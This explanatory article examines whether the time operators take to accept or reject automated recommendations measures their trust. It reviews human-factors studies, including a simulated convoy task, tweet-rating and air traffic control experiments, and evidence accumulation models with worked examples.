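# Decision time as a measure of trust in automated recommendations

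## What is being timed when an operator answers a recommendation

Decision time is the time from when a machine's recommendation appears to when a person accepts or rejects it. A computer can log it without interrupting anyone, so researchers who study automation, and more recently advice from AI systems, often record it. Many of them treat it as a sign of how much the person trusted the machine or how carefully the person thought before answering, which they cannot observe directly.

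*Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017), a US Army Research Laboratory report, describes two experiments. In the first, 60 volunteers each supervised a convoy of three vehicles: the one they rode in, an unmanned ground vehicle and a drone. The convoy followed a planned route through a simulated town. When an icon on the map marked a possible hazard ahead, such as dense fog, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, which the volunteer had to accept or reject. Each volunteer answered 18 suggestions over three missions, and 6 of the 18 were wrong. Volunteers could detect the wrong ones by reading text messages from command, which reported whether a hazard on the map was real or had already cleared. At the same time, they searched camera feeds for hostile targets and answered questions from command, with a new message arriving about every 30 seconds.

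### The attitude and the act

An operator's click on "accept" is an act, not trust itself. Most of this research follows Lee and See's *Trust in Automation* (2004) in defining trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person achieve their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) found thirty measures of trust in the literature, nine of them behavioural, including decision time. It notes that, strictly speaking, the behavioural measures capture the risks a person takes with the system rather than trust itself. Those risks also depend on how dangerous the situation looks and how busy the person is.

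So the supervisor may accept the detour without trusting RoboLeader much, because the camera feeds are taking up her attention. She may also reject it despite trusting RoboLeader a good deal, because command has just told her that the fog has lifted. Wright and colleagues measured trust separately, with a questionnaire that included twelve items on it and that the volunteers filled in once, after the third mission. Each person therefore has only one trust score to compare with 18 clicks.

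Compliance means acting on a recommendation or alarm from the system. In the older research on operators, reliance means not intervening while the system raises no alarm, as when the supervisor lets the convoy roll on between suggestions. Researchers who study AI advice mostly use "reliance" for following the advice, and *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026), a review of how such studies measure reliance, does the same. The supervisor's click on "accept" is therefore compliance in the older research and reliance in the research on AI advice.

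Complacency and automation bias are two problems that can arise when people follow a machine. A complacent operator checks the system less than the task requires. If the supervisor has stopped reading the messages from command, she is complacent even while every detour happens to be right. Automation bias is following automated advice instead of weighing the other available evidence. The supervisor shows it if she has the message about the fog in front of her but gives it no weight and takes the detour because RoboLeader suggested it. Wright and colleagues treat automation bias as the form that complacency takes in decision making, and they score it by counting the wrong suggestions that a volunteer accepted. That count also includes wrong suggestions accepted by a volunteer who weighed everything but misread the map. This is partly why they timed the answers, hoping to tell complacent behaviour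 from error.

A careful operator deliberates and checks before answering. Deliberation is weighing reasons for and against the recommendation. Checking is consulting evidence that could show the recommendation to be wrong. Operators often do both, but they can do either alone. The supervisor can think for ten seconds without looking at a single message, or she can glance at one line from command that settles the question at once.

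### Four outcomes

Crossing her answer with the quality of the advice gives four cases.

| | The advice was right | The advice was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She accepts** | Correct acceptance. Usual reading: well-placed trust | Incorrect acceptance. Usual reading: complacency, automation bias or over-reliance |
| **She rejects** | Incorrect rejection. Usual reading: distrust, under-reliance or a poor grasp of the situation | Correct rejection. Usual reading: she noticed the error |

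"Correct" and "incorrect" describe the person's answer, not the machine's advice, so an incorrect rejection is the rejection of a good suggestion. Wright and colleagues take incorrect rejections to indicate low trust, poor awareness of the situation, or both. Lee and See use broader terms for the two kinds of failure: misuse, when people rely on automation inappropriately, and disuse, when they reject what it can do. They also warn that reliance is often a matter of degree. The convoy task allowed only acceptance or rejection, even if a supervisor half believed the suggestion and would have liked to send the drone ahead to look first.

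The two "correct" cells are hard to interpret on their own. Someone who accepted every detour without reading it would answer 12 of the 18 suggestions correctly, and those acceptances would look exactly like a careful supervisor's. The other six would be answered correctly by someone who rejected everything, even if that person hadn't noticed any errors. Only a comparison across the columns shows whether a person was distinguishing good advice from bad.

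In their review of research on AI advice, Raees and Papangelis distinguish trust, which is an attitude, from reliance, which is the observable act of adopting advice. They also distinguish both from appropriate reliance, which requires a person to tell correct advice from incorrect advice and act accordingly. A person may report high trust in a system because it tends to agree with them, follow it most of the time, and still be unable to tell when it is wrong. Of the 22 experimental papers in the review, 16 report the accuracy of final decisions, eight report how often people agreed with the AI, and eight report how often they switched to its answer. None of these measures establishes appropriate reliance, since a good system will improve the accuracy of people who follow it blindly. The review's lists of measures don't include time, so these distinctions don't explain what a fast or slow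 answer means. Interpreting decision time requires examining what happens between the recommendation and the answer.

### What fills the interval

The supervisor does at least five things between the alert and the click. She notices the suggestion, which may take a while if she is busy with the camera feeds, and reads it. She evaluates it by deliberating, checking or both, though she may hardly evaluate it at all. Then she chooses, and moves the mouse to click. Researchers who build mathematical models of choice call the time spent on noticing, reading and moving non-decision time.

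Only the time spent evaluating the recommendation bears at all directly on trust or care, and it may be a small part of the total. A longer message lengthens the interval even if the operator thinks no harder about it. In the convoy experiments, one group of volunteers saw only a recommendation, a second also saw the reason for it, and a third saw the recommendation, the reason and the age of the information behind it. Wright and colleagues expected the difference in reading time to be negligible, which is plausible for a few extra words but would not be for an AI system that attaches a paragraph of explanation to each answer.

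The five parts can also overlap or repeat. People start to evaluate a sentence before they finish reading it, and they may reread it after looking at the map. Subtracting a separately measured reading time from the total therefore gives only a rough estimate of thinking time.

### Where the clock starts and stops

The published decision time also depends on which events the software records. The following invented timeline shows how many seconds after the same alert two supervisors, A and B, reach each point. The suggestion takes two seconds to appear in full, and each supervisor must open and acknowledge the message before answering.

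| Event | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Alert appears, text begins | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Text complete | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Supervisor opens the message | 5.0 | 2.0 |
| Supervisor finishes reading and clicks "acknowledge" | 7.5 | 4.5 |
| Supervisor finishes comparing it with the map and command's messages | 12.5 | 11.5 |
| Supervisor settles on an answer | 13.5 | 12.5 |
| Final click | 14.0 | 13.0 |

Operator A was watching a camera feed and opened the message late. Operator B opened it as soon as the text was complete, then spent seven seconds on the evidence, compared with A's five. The decision time recorded for each answer would depend on which interval was timed.

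| Start and end of the clock | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Alert to acknowledgement | 7.5 s | 4.5 s |
| Alert to final click | 14.0 s | 13.0 s |
| End of text to final click | 12.0 s | 11.0 s |
| Opening of the message to final click | 9.0 s | 11.0 s |

Supervisor A is slower if timing starts at the alert, but supervisor B is slower if it starts when the supervisor opens the message. A researcher who treats slowness as a sign of care would judge a different supervisor to be more careful depending on the starting point. If timing stops at the acknowledgement, it leaves out all the time spent comparing the recommendation with the evidence.

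Wright and colleagues define decision time as the interval from the agent's alert to the choice of route, which is the second line of that table. In their task, the volunteer had 15 seconds to click "acknowledge", and the simulation then paused until the volunteer accepted or rejected the detour. Decision time therefore includes a period when the convoy is moving and there are targets to find, followed by a pause in which the volunteer can think for as long as they like. The acknowledgement does not mark the start of thinking, because a volunteer could read the suggestion, study the map and decide before clicking "acknowledge", then answer immediately.

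The time limit also makes it unclear how to count a missing response. If the 15 seconds had run out, RoboLeader would have kept the convoy on its original route, the same outcome as a rejection, even though the volunteer had made no decision. All the volunteers acknowledged in time, so this did not happen. If some people do miss the limit in a study, the researchers have to say whether they drop those cases or count them as slow rejections.

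Kohn and colleagues list response time separately from decision time. Response time is how long a person takes to react to an event, such as an alarm, on a task that the automation is handling. Researchers conventionally interpret a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of too much trust, but a slow decision about advice as a sign of too little. Timing an operator from the alert to the final click adds the two measures together.

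### Answering first or seeing the advice at once

Even when studies agree on when to start and stop timing, what the person does in that interval depends on the experiment's design. In an advice-first design, which Raees and Papangelis call concurrent, the person sees the case and the recommendation together and gives one answer. In an answer-first design, which they call sequential, the person works through the case alone, records an answer, then sees the advice and may revise. The sequential design now dominates. Of the 22 papers they reviewed, 20 use it and 4 use the concurrent design, with some using both.

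It is popular because the recorded first answer allows finer measures. The review's "traditional" view of reliance requires only the advice and the final answer, and it sorts cases much as the four outcomes above do. Ten of the papers use this view. Another ten use the "appropriateness" view, which counts only cases where the person's first answer or the advice was right, but not both. Suppose a person starts out wrong and receives right advice in 20 cases, and switches to it in 14. Their relative AI reliance is 14 out of 20, or 0.7. If the same person starts out right and receives wrong advice in 10 cases, and keeps the right answer in 4, their relative self-reliance is 0.4. The final answers alone would not show that this person is good at accepting right advice but poor at resisting wrong advice. The remaining two papers use a "dominance" view, which is based on whether the technology's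 influence on the person was beneficial or harmful.

Asking for an answer before the advice as well as after it makes some terms ambiguous. Raees and Papangelis define over-reliance in their text as accepting incorrect advice, but the formula in their appendix counts only cases where the advice led a person to change a correct first answer to an incorrect one. Keeping a wrong first answer after seeing incorrect advice that matches it therefore counts as over-reliance under the definition in the text but not under the formula. Kohn and colleagues note a similar disagreement about compliance, which some researchers count only when the person's own answer differed from the recommendation.

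In an advice-first design, decision time includes the work on the case, such as reading the loan application or studying the X-ray, as well as judging the advice. In an answer-first design, the operator has finished that work before the advice appears, so the time covers only reading the advice, comparing it with their own answer, and keeping or changing that answer. When the two match, there is almost nothing left to do, and a click after one second may reflect agreement and no particular trust in the machine. Averaging the times from agreements and disagreements therefore produces a number that depends heavily on how often the operator and the machine happened to agree.

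Suppose one operator works on a case without advice for 12 seconds, then sees the advice and confirms her answer 2 seconds later. Another sees the case and the advice together and answers in 9 seconds. Timed from when the advice appears, the first operator took 2 seconds and the second took 9, although the first spent 14 seconds on the case in total.

The convoy task falls between the two designs. RoboLeader's suggestion came without any request for a prior answer, so the task is nominally advice-first. But the hazards showed on the map, and a supervisor who had kept up with command's messages could have decided about the fog before the alert appeared. In that case, she finished her evaluation before timing began, and the log does not record when.

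## Reading fast answers as trust and slow answers as distrust

In the standard interpretation of decision time, which Kohn and colleagues give in their review of trust measures, a faster decision implies greater trust. A slower one implies that the person wanted to evaluate the options before complying, which indicates distrust or a lack of trust. By this interpretation, a supervisor who accepts RoboLeader's detour in three seconds trusts it more than one who takes nine.

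For this reading, Kohn and colleagues cite *Brains or Beauty*, a 2017 article by Yuksel, Collisson and Czerwinski about trust between people and software agents. Yuksel and colleagues timed participants' decisions and also asked them to judge how reliable or accurate the agent was. Kohn and colleagues class such judgments as perceptions of the system's ability, which is one of the things that lead a person to trust it, and they caution against using them alone to measure trust. Someone can rate an agent as accurate and still not want to depend on it when a mistake would be serious. If people decide faster when they think an agent is competent, that supports the standard reading but doesn't quite establish it. The review also doesn't give a figure for how much faster a trusting person answers, which a researcher would need to know whether a difference of two seconds is meaningful.

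### The argument behind the reading

Written out, the argument has three premises.

1. An operator who trusts the system checks its advice less.
2. An operator who checks less answers sooner.
3. Nothing else shortens the answer as much as trust does.

The premises about checking imply that trust produces fast answers. A researcher with a log of times wants to infer trust from fast answers, which also requires the claim about other causes to be true. If an easy case or a heavy workload speeds people up just as much, many of the fast answers in the log will come from people who don't particularly trust the system. Kohn and colleagues call this an example of the inverse problem in psychology, the problem of inferring causes from behaviour that several causes could have produced.

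There is reasonable evidence that trust reduces checking. Kohn and colleagues cite work by Hergeth and colleagues on highly automated driving, in which people with more trust in the automation monitored it less. They also cite work by Tenhundfeld and colleagues that linked more monitoring of a self-parking car to more distrust. In both cases, people watched a machine carry out a task, which is different from looking up evidence about a recommendation. The claim can also be circular. Researchers often count checking as a measure of distrust, which makes "trust reduces checking" true by definition. Testing the claim requires a separate measure of trust, such as a rating.

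How much people check also depends on things other than trust. Checking takes time and effort, which people weigh against the benefit. In one experiment that Kohn and colleagues mention, Pak and colleagues imposed a 30-second penalty each time a participant verified the advice of a health decision aid. A participant who skipped the check may have doubted the advice but not wanted to wait. Conversely, there is some evidence that operators with too little to do check routinely, whatever they think of the system.

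The claim that less checking means a shorter answer holds best when checks are slow, when people can only make them after the recommendation appears, and when they have nothing else to do in the meantime. With a 30-second penalty for checking, it is almost always true. But if one line from command settles whether the fog has lifted, the convoy supervisor can check in a second, and a colleague who checks nothing but hesitates over the map will take longer than she does. Anything she checked before the suggestion arrived isn't counted in the decision time. She might also skip the check and spend the time she saved looking at a camera feed before she clicks.

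### Why the sign reverses for alarms

Response time is read the opposite way, so a slow reaction counts as a sign of high trust. Kohn and colleagues explain that people who have been depending on the automation aren't ready to step in and need more effort and time to switch to the task. The three studies the review cites for this are all about automated driving.

Trust can shorten or lengthen decision time, as two invented cases show. In the first, timing starts when RoboLeader suggests a detour. A supervisor who trusts it reads the message in two seconds and clicks a second later, so her decision time is three seconds. A supervisor who doesn't trust it spends six more seconds reading messages from command, so hers is nine. In the second case, a car is steering itself when an alarm sounds for the driver to take the wheel. A driver who trusts the car has been reading his phone. He needs three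 seconds to look up and understand the situation and one more to take hold of the wheel, so his response time is four seconds. A driver who distrusts the car has been watching the road with his hands near the wheel, and he takes over in a second and a half.

Trust reduced checking in both cases. The supervisor would have checked after the clock started, so skipping the check made her faster. The driver would have checked by watching the road before the clock started, so skipping it left him unprepared and made him slower. The two measures also time different acts, since she was judging advice and he was taking back a task he had handed over.

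Many real tasks combine the two. Suppose a warning light signals a fault during a flight, and the pilot has to confirm or dismiss the warning. If she trusts the warning system, she may turn to the warning two seconds later than a distrustful pilot would, because she hasn't been watching the gauges, and then take two seconds less to believe it. Their total times would be the same.

It is unclear from the published definitions whether a fast response in such a case indicates trust or distrust. Kohn and colleagues give an alarm as an example of an event for response time, where slow means trusting. Yet when they discuss behavioural measures together, they describe decision time as the time between the alert and the operator's response or decision, where fast means trusting. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025), in *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation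 Tasks*, include response time among the behavioural indicators of trust recommended for aeromedical settings. They define it as how long the operator takes to act after a prompt or alert from the automation, which covers both the supervisor and the driver. Two laboratories could therefore record the same response time and report opposite levels of trust.

Kohn and colleagues are less sure of response time than of the other measures. They assign each of their nine behavioural measures except response time to a part of the trust model they use. They also call the evidence on response time mixed.

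### Direct tests of trust against time

A direct test must measure both trust and decision time and check whether they vary together. In *The Role of Trust as a Mediator*, a thesis that also became a 2015 journal article with three co-authors, Chancey had 44 participants do a flight simulation task while responding to a signalling system. Each participant used the system at 90% and 60% reliability. The system was prone to false alarms for some participants and to misses for others.

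Chancey asked whether trust mediates the effect of reliability on behaviour, meaning that reliability changes trust and trust changes what people do. The calculation multiplies how much the change in reliability raises trust by how much each extra point of trust changes behaviour when reliability stays the same. In an invented example, the more reliable system raises trust by 2 points, and each point of trust raises agreement with the system by 4 percentage points. Trust then accounts for 8 percentage points of the rise in agreement. If agreement rises by 20 points in total, the other 12 come through something other than trust, so trust partly mediates the effect.

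Chancey found partial mediation of this kind for the agreement rate but none for reaction time. Trust also did not mediate the effects of error type on either measure. Poor trust ratings are an unlikely explanation for the lack of a link with reaction time, because the same ratings helped to explain how often people agreed with the system.

The result counts against using time as a general measure of trust, though the two could still be linked in some tasks. With 44 participants, the study could have missed a weak effect. Responding to the signalling system was also a secondary task, so reaction time would have included turning away from the flight simulation as well as judging the signal. Trust could have slowed one of these steps and sped up the other, as with the warning light. Chancey concluded more broadly that researchers should be cautious about defining trust as a kind of behaviour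 at all.

Dechant, Poeller and colleagues (2023), in *Assessing the relationship between subjective trust, confidence measurements, and mouse trajectory characteristics*, came much closer to measuring decision time. They analysed data from 146 people in the United Kingdom who judged online whether tweets were offensive, with help from a simulated AI. Each person judged the same 20 tweets twice, once with an AI that was right 90% of the time and once with one that was right 60% of the time, and the screen displayed the AI's accuracy. Participants read each tweet and then pressed a button, and the AI's suggestion appeared below the tweet. The researchers timed them from that press until they clicked "offensive" or "not offensive", which excluded most of the time spent reading the tweet. After each answer, and before learning whether it was right, participants rated their trust in the AI and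 their confidence in their own decision.

Consistent with the standard reading, people spent longer on trials where they reported less trust in the AI. The standardised coefficient was −0.07, so when trust was one standard deviation higher, decision time was 0.07 standard deviations shorter. If the times had a standard deviation of six seconds, the difference would be about 0.4 seconds. The full statistical model, which also included age, gender, the AI's accuracy and the participant's confidence, explained 3% of the variation in time.

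An effect of this size is of little use for judging any single answer. Suppose trust is one standard deviation above average in one trial and one standard deviation below average in another. If the times followed a bell curve, the high-trust trial would be faster in about 54 out of 100 such pairs, compared with 50 by chance.

Confidence was more strongly related to decision time than trust was, with a coefficient of −0.13. People who were sure of their own decision answered faster whatever they thought of the AI, and trust made less difference to their times than to those of people who were less sure. A fast answer in this task was therefore better evidence of confidence than of trust in the AI.

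Dechant and colleagues also recorded how long people waited before they first moved the mouse. They had expected trusting people to start sooner, since someone who intends to follow the AI has less to think about. Trust did not predict the wait, although confidence did. But higher trust went with a faster average cursor speed and a slightly shorter path to the button. People can think while they move, so the wait isn't a pure measure of thinking. Even so, if fast answers reflect trust, the effect should most likely have shown up in the wait, and it didn't.

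Contrary to the standard reading, Dechant and colleagues report that people with low trust were likely to be very fast when the AI was the inaccurate one. This makes sense if distrust can lead people to ignore advice as well as to check it. Someone who knows that the AI is wrong four times in ten, and who has already read the tweet, can quickly give the answer they had in mind. Trusting and dismissive people would then both be quick, and the slow answers would come from people who were undecided about the advice. However, the evidence for this pattern is thin. The model included a term for whether the effect of trust varied with confidence, but none for whether it varied with the AI's accuracy, so the pattern could be chance.

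The experiment may have underestimated the effect. Little was at stake for people judging tweets online, and by Lee and See's definition trust only matters when a person is vulnerable to the outcome. Participants could reread the tweet or think harder, but they had no outside evidence like command's messages to consult. The experiment therefore tests whether trust and decision time are related, but not whether checking explains the relationship. Trust could make a much larger difference to decision time when a check takes half a minute.

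The result is also weaker than it looks. The analysis treats 5,840 trials as independent observations, although each person contributed 40. A few people who were generally both slow and distrustful could produce the overall association, even if no one's decision times changed with their trust from one tweet to the next. Participants also rated their trust after answering, so someone who had struggled over a tweet might have reported less trust because of the struggle.

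### Acceptance as a measure of trust

Researchers who log decision times nearly always log the answers too, and the answers may be a better guide to trust. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) compared people's trust ratings with what they did next. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms, both with the help of a simulated AI. Each person worked through 30 problems. For each problem, they answered alone, saw the AI's prediction and its stated confidence, gave a final answer, learned the correct answer, and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

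Srinivasan and Thomason looked only at problems where the person's first answer differed from the AI's, because people who already agree with the AI almost always keep their answer. They grouped these problems by the trust rating the person had given after the previous one, and calculated how often people switched to the AI's answer at each rating. The correlation between trust and switching was between 0.80 and 0.95, depending on the task and the version of the AI.

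Those figures can't be fairly compared with the much smaller coefficient of −0.07 for decision time, because Srinivasan and Thomason correlated averages for each level of trust. Averaging removes most of the variation between individual decisions. Suppose people switch 30% of the time when their trust is 2, 50% when it is 5 and 70% when it is 8, with equally many decisions at each level. The correlation is 1 across the three averages, which lie on a straight line, but only about 0.33 across the individual decisions. Averaging the tweet-rating times in the same way would probably have strengthened their correlation with trust. Chancey's experiment allows a fairer comparison because it used the same people, system and trust ratings for both measures. It found a link between trust and agreement but none between trust and reaction time.

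Unlike decision times, answers also show which errors go with high and low trust. The doctors in Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise. Both differences fit the usual readings of incorrect acceptances and rejections. But the experiment didn't assign the doctors a level of trust, so trust may not have caused the differences. A doctor who doubted her own diagnosis might have both rated the AI highly and switched to its answer for that reason.

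Acceptance can also fail as a measure of trust. Ranes and colleagues had 17 military aviators run several simulated flight tasks at once, with automation available for four of the tasks. The aviators filled in one questionnaire on their general tendency to trust technology and, after each trial, another on their trust in this automation. Neither questionnaire predicted how much they used the automation, although they followed more of its prompts when their workload was higher. The sample was small, and a questionnaire at the end of a trial may miss changes that a rating after every decision would pick up. Following a prompt also meant handing over a task, which a busy person has good reason to do even if they doubt the automation.

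If decision time did measure trust, it would have an advantage over acceptance. When the operator and the machine agree from the start, acceptance provides almost no evidence of trust, but there is still a time to record. Time is also a finer measure, since it can vary by fractions of a second while an answer is only yes or no. A good indirect measure would be useful, because Srinivasan and Thomason had little success estimating trust from a log of the interaction. They tried formulas based on the AI's recent accuracy, how it compared with the person, and its confidence, as well as a statistical model that estimated the change in trust after each problem. On sessions set aside for testing, the estimates correlated between 0.25 and 0.51 with the trust people reported, and they were poor at identifying when it was very high or very low. None of the formulas used decision time, so it might still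 add something, but the effect in the tweet task suggests that it wouldn't add much.

### Studying the decision instead of trust

Drnec, Marathe and colleagues (2016), in *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience*, argue that researchers should study decisions directly instead of using trust to predict behaviour, mainly because people with the same level of trust can act differently. They cite people who reported high trust in an automated system but chose to run the process by hand, and others who reported low trust but still overused a poor system, particularly when they were busy. Perceived risk, self-confidence and personality also affect what people do, so even a perfect measure of someone's trust wouldn't be enough to predict their next action.

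Drnec and colleagues also give a practical reason to study the moments before an operator answers. People who study trust in automation usually want to know whether operators will use it well, and once an operator has accepted bad advice, it is too late to prevent the mistake. Drnec and colleagues treat accepting or rejecting advice as a value-based decision, in which a person weighs what each option is worth given its risks. Neuroscientists have found that such decisions follow a fairly regular course, with bodily signals that instruments can detect. If those signals appeared early enough, a system might be able to intervene before the operator answers.

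Drnec and colleagues' claim that levels of trust aren't predictive now looks too strong. In Srinivasan and Thomason's experiment, people's last trust rating did predict, on average, how often they would switch on the next problem. But Drnec and colleagues want to predict individual decisions, which can be very uncertain even when the average rate of switching is known. A designer can still learn something from doctors' trust ratings about whether they will over-rely on a new system in general, but a system that has to decide whether to interrupt one doctor at a given moment needs more information.

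Under this proposal, a researcher would treat nine seconds as evidence about how the supervisor reached her answer, and would not assume that distrust made her slow. The time is no easier to interpret, because the researcher still has to connect it to some account of what the supervisor was doing. In 2016 Drnec and colleagues offered hypotheses about how to make that connection through bodily signals, as a direction for research. They had not yet built a system that could recognise a bad acceptance before it happened.

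## How the same decision time can come from different mental processes

Evidence accumulation models treat a decision as a build-up of noisy evidence that ends when it reaches the threshold for one answer, so the same process determines both the answer and its time. Researchers long applied these models only to simple laboratory choices, but *Evidence accumulation modelling in the wild* (Boag, Strickland and colleagues, 2023) reviews more recent uses in air traffic control, driving and the reading of medical images. In these models, haste, skill and trust can all shorten the time a person takes to accept a recommendation by the same amount, although they have very different effects on how often the person accepts bad advice.

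### The drift diffusion model

The drift diffusion model is the best-known version for choices between two answers. It represents the supervisor's evidence about RoboLeader's detour as a single number, which rises with each reason to accept and falls with each reason to reject. She accepts the detour if the number reaches an upper threshold and rejects it if the number drops to zero. The process depends on four quantities.

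| Quantity | Meaning | What might change it in the convoy task |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence strength, v | How far the evidence moves per second, on average, towards the right answer | A clearer map, or more practice at reading it |
| Threshold separation, a | The distance between "reject" at 0 and "accept" at a | A warning that mistakes are costly |
| Starting point, z | Where the evidence stands before she evaluates the suggestion | A run of good suggestions |
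| Non-decision time | Time spent noticing, reading and clicking | A longer message |

Experiments support reading the quantities this way. Strickland, Boag and colleagues (2026), in *An illustrative guide to expressing cognitive theories using evidence accumulation modelling*, list the manipulations that researchers use to test them. Asking people to favour accuracy over speed raises the thresholds, and making the material easier to tell apart strengthens the evidence. Making one answer more common or penalising one kind of error more heavily biases people towards an answer. Requiring a more elaborate physical response lengthens non-decision time. They add that a manipulation rarely affects only one quantity.

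Evidence has no natural unit, so modellers fix the scale by setting the noise to 1. With a drift rate of v = 1, drift moves the evidence 0.01 in the right direction in a hundredth of a second, while noise typically moves it 0.1 in either direction. After one second the two amounts are equal, and after four seconds drift has moved the evidence by 4 and noise typically by only 2. Waiting therefore makes an answer more accurate, so a person who sets her thresholds far apart makes fewer mistakes.

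If she starts halfway between the thresholds, two formulas give her average choice time and her accuracy.

Mean choice time = (a / 2v) × tanh(va / 2)

Accuracy = 1 / (1 + exp(−va))

The function tanh rises from 0 towards 1 as the number in the brackets grows. With baseline values of v = 1, a = 2 and z = 1, the mean choice time is 1 × tanh(1), or 0.76 seconds, and the accuracy is 1 / (1 + exp(−2)), or 88%. She therefore accepts 88% of right suggestions and 12% of wrong ones. The mean decision time in the log would be 0.76 seconds plus the non-decision time.

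### Three fast acceptances

Acceptance can fall to about a third of a second in three ways, each of which changes one feature of the baseline.

| | v | a | z | Mean time to accept | Mean time to reject | Right advice accepted | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.76 s | 0.76 s | 88% | 12% |
| Less caution | 1 | 1.2 | 0.6 | 0.32 s | 0.32 s | 77% | 23% |
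| Stronger evidence | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0.33 s | 0.33 s | 99.8% | 0.2% |
| Start close to "accept" | 1 | 2 | 1.6 | 0.34 s | 1.02 s | 98% | 44% |

The less cautious supervisor resembles someone in a hurry. She decides on little evidence either way, so she accepts more bad suggestions and rejects more good ones. The supervisor with stronger evidence resembles a skilled operator, who reads the map so well that she is both quick and almost always right. The supervisor who starts close to "accept" resembles someone who trusts RoboLeader. She needs little evidence to accept a detour but a lot to reject one.

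The last row needs formulas that allow for a starting point that isn't midway between the thresholds. The share of wrong advice she accepts is (exp(2vz) − 1) / (exp(2va) − 1), which is 23.5 / 53.6, or 44%. Her mean time to accept is (a/v) × coth(va) − (z/v) × coth(vz), where coth is 1 divided by tanh. This gives 2.07 − 1.74, or about 0.34 seconds. Replacing z with a − z, the distance to the other threshold, gives her mean time to reject, which is 2.07 − 1.05, or 1.02 seconds.

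A researcher who looked only at acceptance times couldn't tell these three supervisors apart. Shortening the message so that it took 0.43 seconds less to read would also make acceptances 0.43 seconds faster, without changing the supervisor's errors. The researcher could separate the cases by also looking at how often each supervisor accepted wrong advice and how long her rejections took.

When the advice is wrong, the trusting supervisor accepts 44% of suggestions in 0.34 seconds and rejects the other 56% in 1.02 seconds. Her average of 0.72 seconds is barely below the baseline of 0.76, even though she accepts nearly four times as many wrong suggestions as at baseline. An analysis that pools acceptances and rejections could therefore show very little of this effect.

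Her lean towards accepting may be justified. A starting point of 1.6 is ideal for someone who has this much evidence and knows that 77% of the suggestions are right. If that figure is true, she has exactly the same overall error rate as the baseline supervisor, about 12%, and takes 0.44 seconds on average rather than 0.76. But about 85% of her errors are incorrect acceptances, which could be disastrous if taking a bad detour does far more harm than missing a good one. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion with a model that leaves out time: a general tendency to accept the AI's advice improves joint performance when the AI is more accurate than the person, but can do harm when the person is more accurate.

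The model in *Beyond AI advice* comes from signal detection theory. It uses the rates at which a person follows correct and incorrect advice to separate their general tendency to accept advice from their ability to tell good advice from bad. It would correctly identify which of the four supervisors leans towards accepting, but it would misjudge the hasty one. Her score for telling good advice from bad would fall from about 2.4 to 1.5, as if she were worse at reading the map. Her evidence is as strong as before, and she has only stopped collecting it sooner, which shows in her decision times.

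Trust could also affect how the supervisor's evidence moves instead of where it starts. She might start halfway between accepting and rejecting but treat the suggestion itself as a reason to accept, which adds 1 per second to the movement of her evidence toward accepting. When the suggestion is right, her own evidence brings the total to 2 per second, and she accepts 98% of the time, in about 0.48 seconds. When it is wrong, her own evidence cancels the effect of the suggestion, so she accepts half the time and takes one second on average to give either answer. Both kinds of trust speed up the acceptance of good advice, but in this version incorrect acceptances are slow.

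A researcher's choice of thresholds can also accidentally rule out one of these explanations. *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt* (2023), a study of the placebo effect in people who believe an AI is helping them, describes a basic version of the model whose two thresholds represent a correct and an incorrect answer. This version works well for measuring speed and caution. But "accept" is the correct answer in some trials and the incorrect one in others, so a single starting point between those thresholds can't represent a lean towards accepting.

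### Advice in simulated air traffic control

Fitting a model is the reverse of the worked example: the researcher starts with a person's answers and times and searches for the quantities that best reproduce them. Strickland, Heathcote and colleagues (2021), in *Inhibitory cognitive control allows automated advice to improve accuracy while minimizing misuse*, did this for 24 people who each judged 2,400 pairs of aircraft over two sessions. For each pair, they had up to eight seconds to press a key indicating whether the aircraft would pass too close to each other. In half the trials, an automated aid gave a verdict, "conflict" or "non-conflict", and it was right 90% of the time. The verdict was on the screen with the aircraft, so the recorded times include time spent on the aircraft as well as on the advice.

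Strickland and colleagues compared these trials with unaided ones that used matching pairs of aircraft.

| | Accuracy with aid | Accuracy without aid | Mean time of correct answers with aid | Mean time of correct answers without aid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advice right | 94% | 89% | 2.08 s | 2.03 s |
| Advice wrong | 73% | 89% | 2.48 s | 2.02 s |

Correct advice made people more accurate but no faster. Wrong advice led to many more errors, and when people resisted it, they took nearly half a second longer than they needed for similar aircraft without the aid. On the standard reading of decision time, people who use an aid should accept its advice quickly. These people clearly used the aid, but they accepted its advice no sooner than they would have reached the same answer alone.

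To explain the pattern, Strickland and colleagues fitted a different accumulation model, the linear ballistic accumulator. In this model, each answer has its own running total of evidence, and the first total to reach its threshold determines the answer. Advice could speed up the total for the recommended answer (excitation) or slow down the total for the other answer (inhibition).

A made-up example shows how the processes differ. The correct and incorrect answers each have a running total, and the first to reach 2 wins. The correct answer's total grows by 1 per second and the incorrect answer's by 0.6, so without advice the correct answer wins after 2 seconds. The advice changes one of these rates by 0.2. For simplicity, the example leaves out the random variation that sometimes lets the incorrect answer win.

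| Effect of the advice | Correct answer when the advice is right | Correct answer when the advice is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Excitation only | 1.67 s | 2.0 s |
| Inhibition only | 2.0 s | 2.5 s |

If advice excites the recommended answer, correct advice speeds up the correct answer. If advice instead inhibits the alternative, correct advice slows only the wrong answer, which makes errors rarer without making correct answers faster, while wrong advice slows the correct answer. The experiment's results look much more like inhibition.

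The fitted model supported the same conclusion. Strickland and colleagues divided each estimated effect by its uncertainty, which gave values of 2.1 to 2.7 for excitation and 9.8 to 13.2 for inhibition. When they simulated decisions from the fitted model, inhibition produced most of the gain in accuracy from correct advice and most of the loss from wrong advice. The thresholds hardly changed, so the aid didn't make people less careful.

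Inhibition also lets people benefit from an aid without leaving the decision to it. Slowing the total for one answer can never push the other total over its threshold, so the person still needs some evidence from the aircraft before she can answer. Strong excitation, however, could trigger an answer by itself, without the person looking at the aircraft. An operator who answers this way fits the usual picture of complacency much better, and she would accept recommendations quickly.

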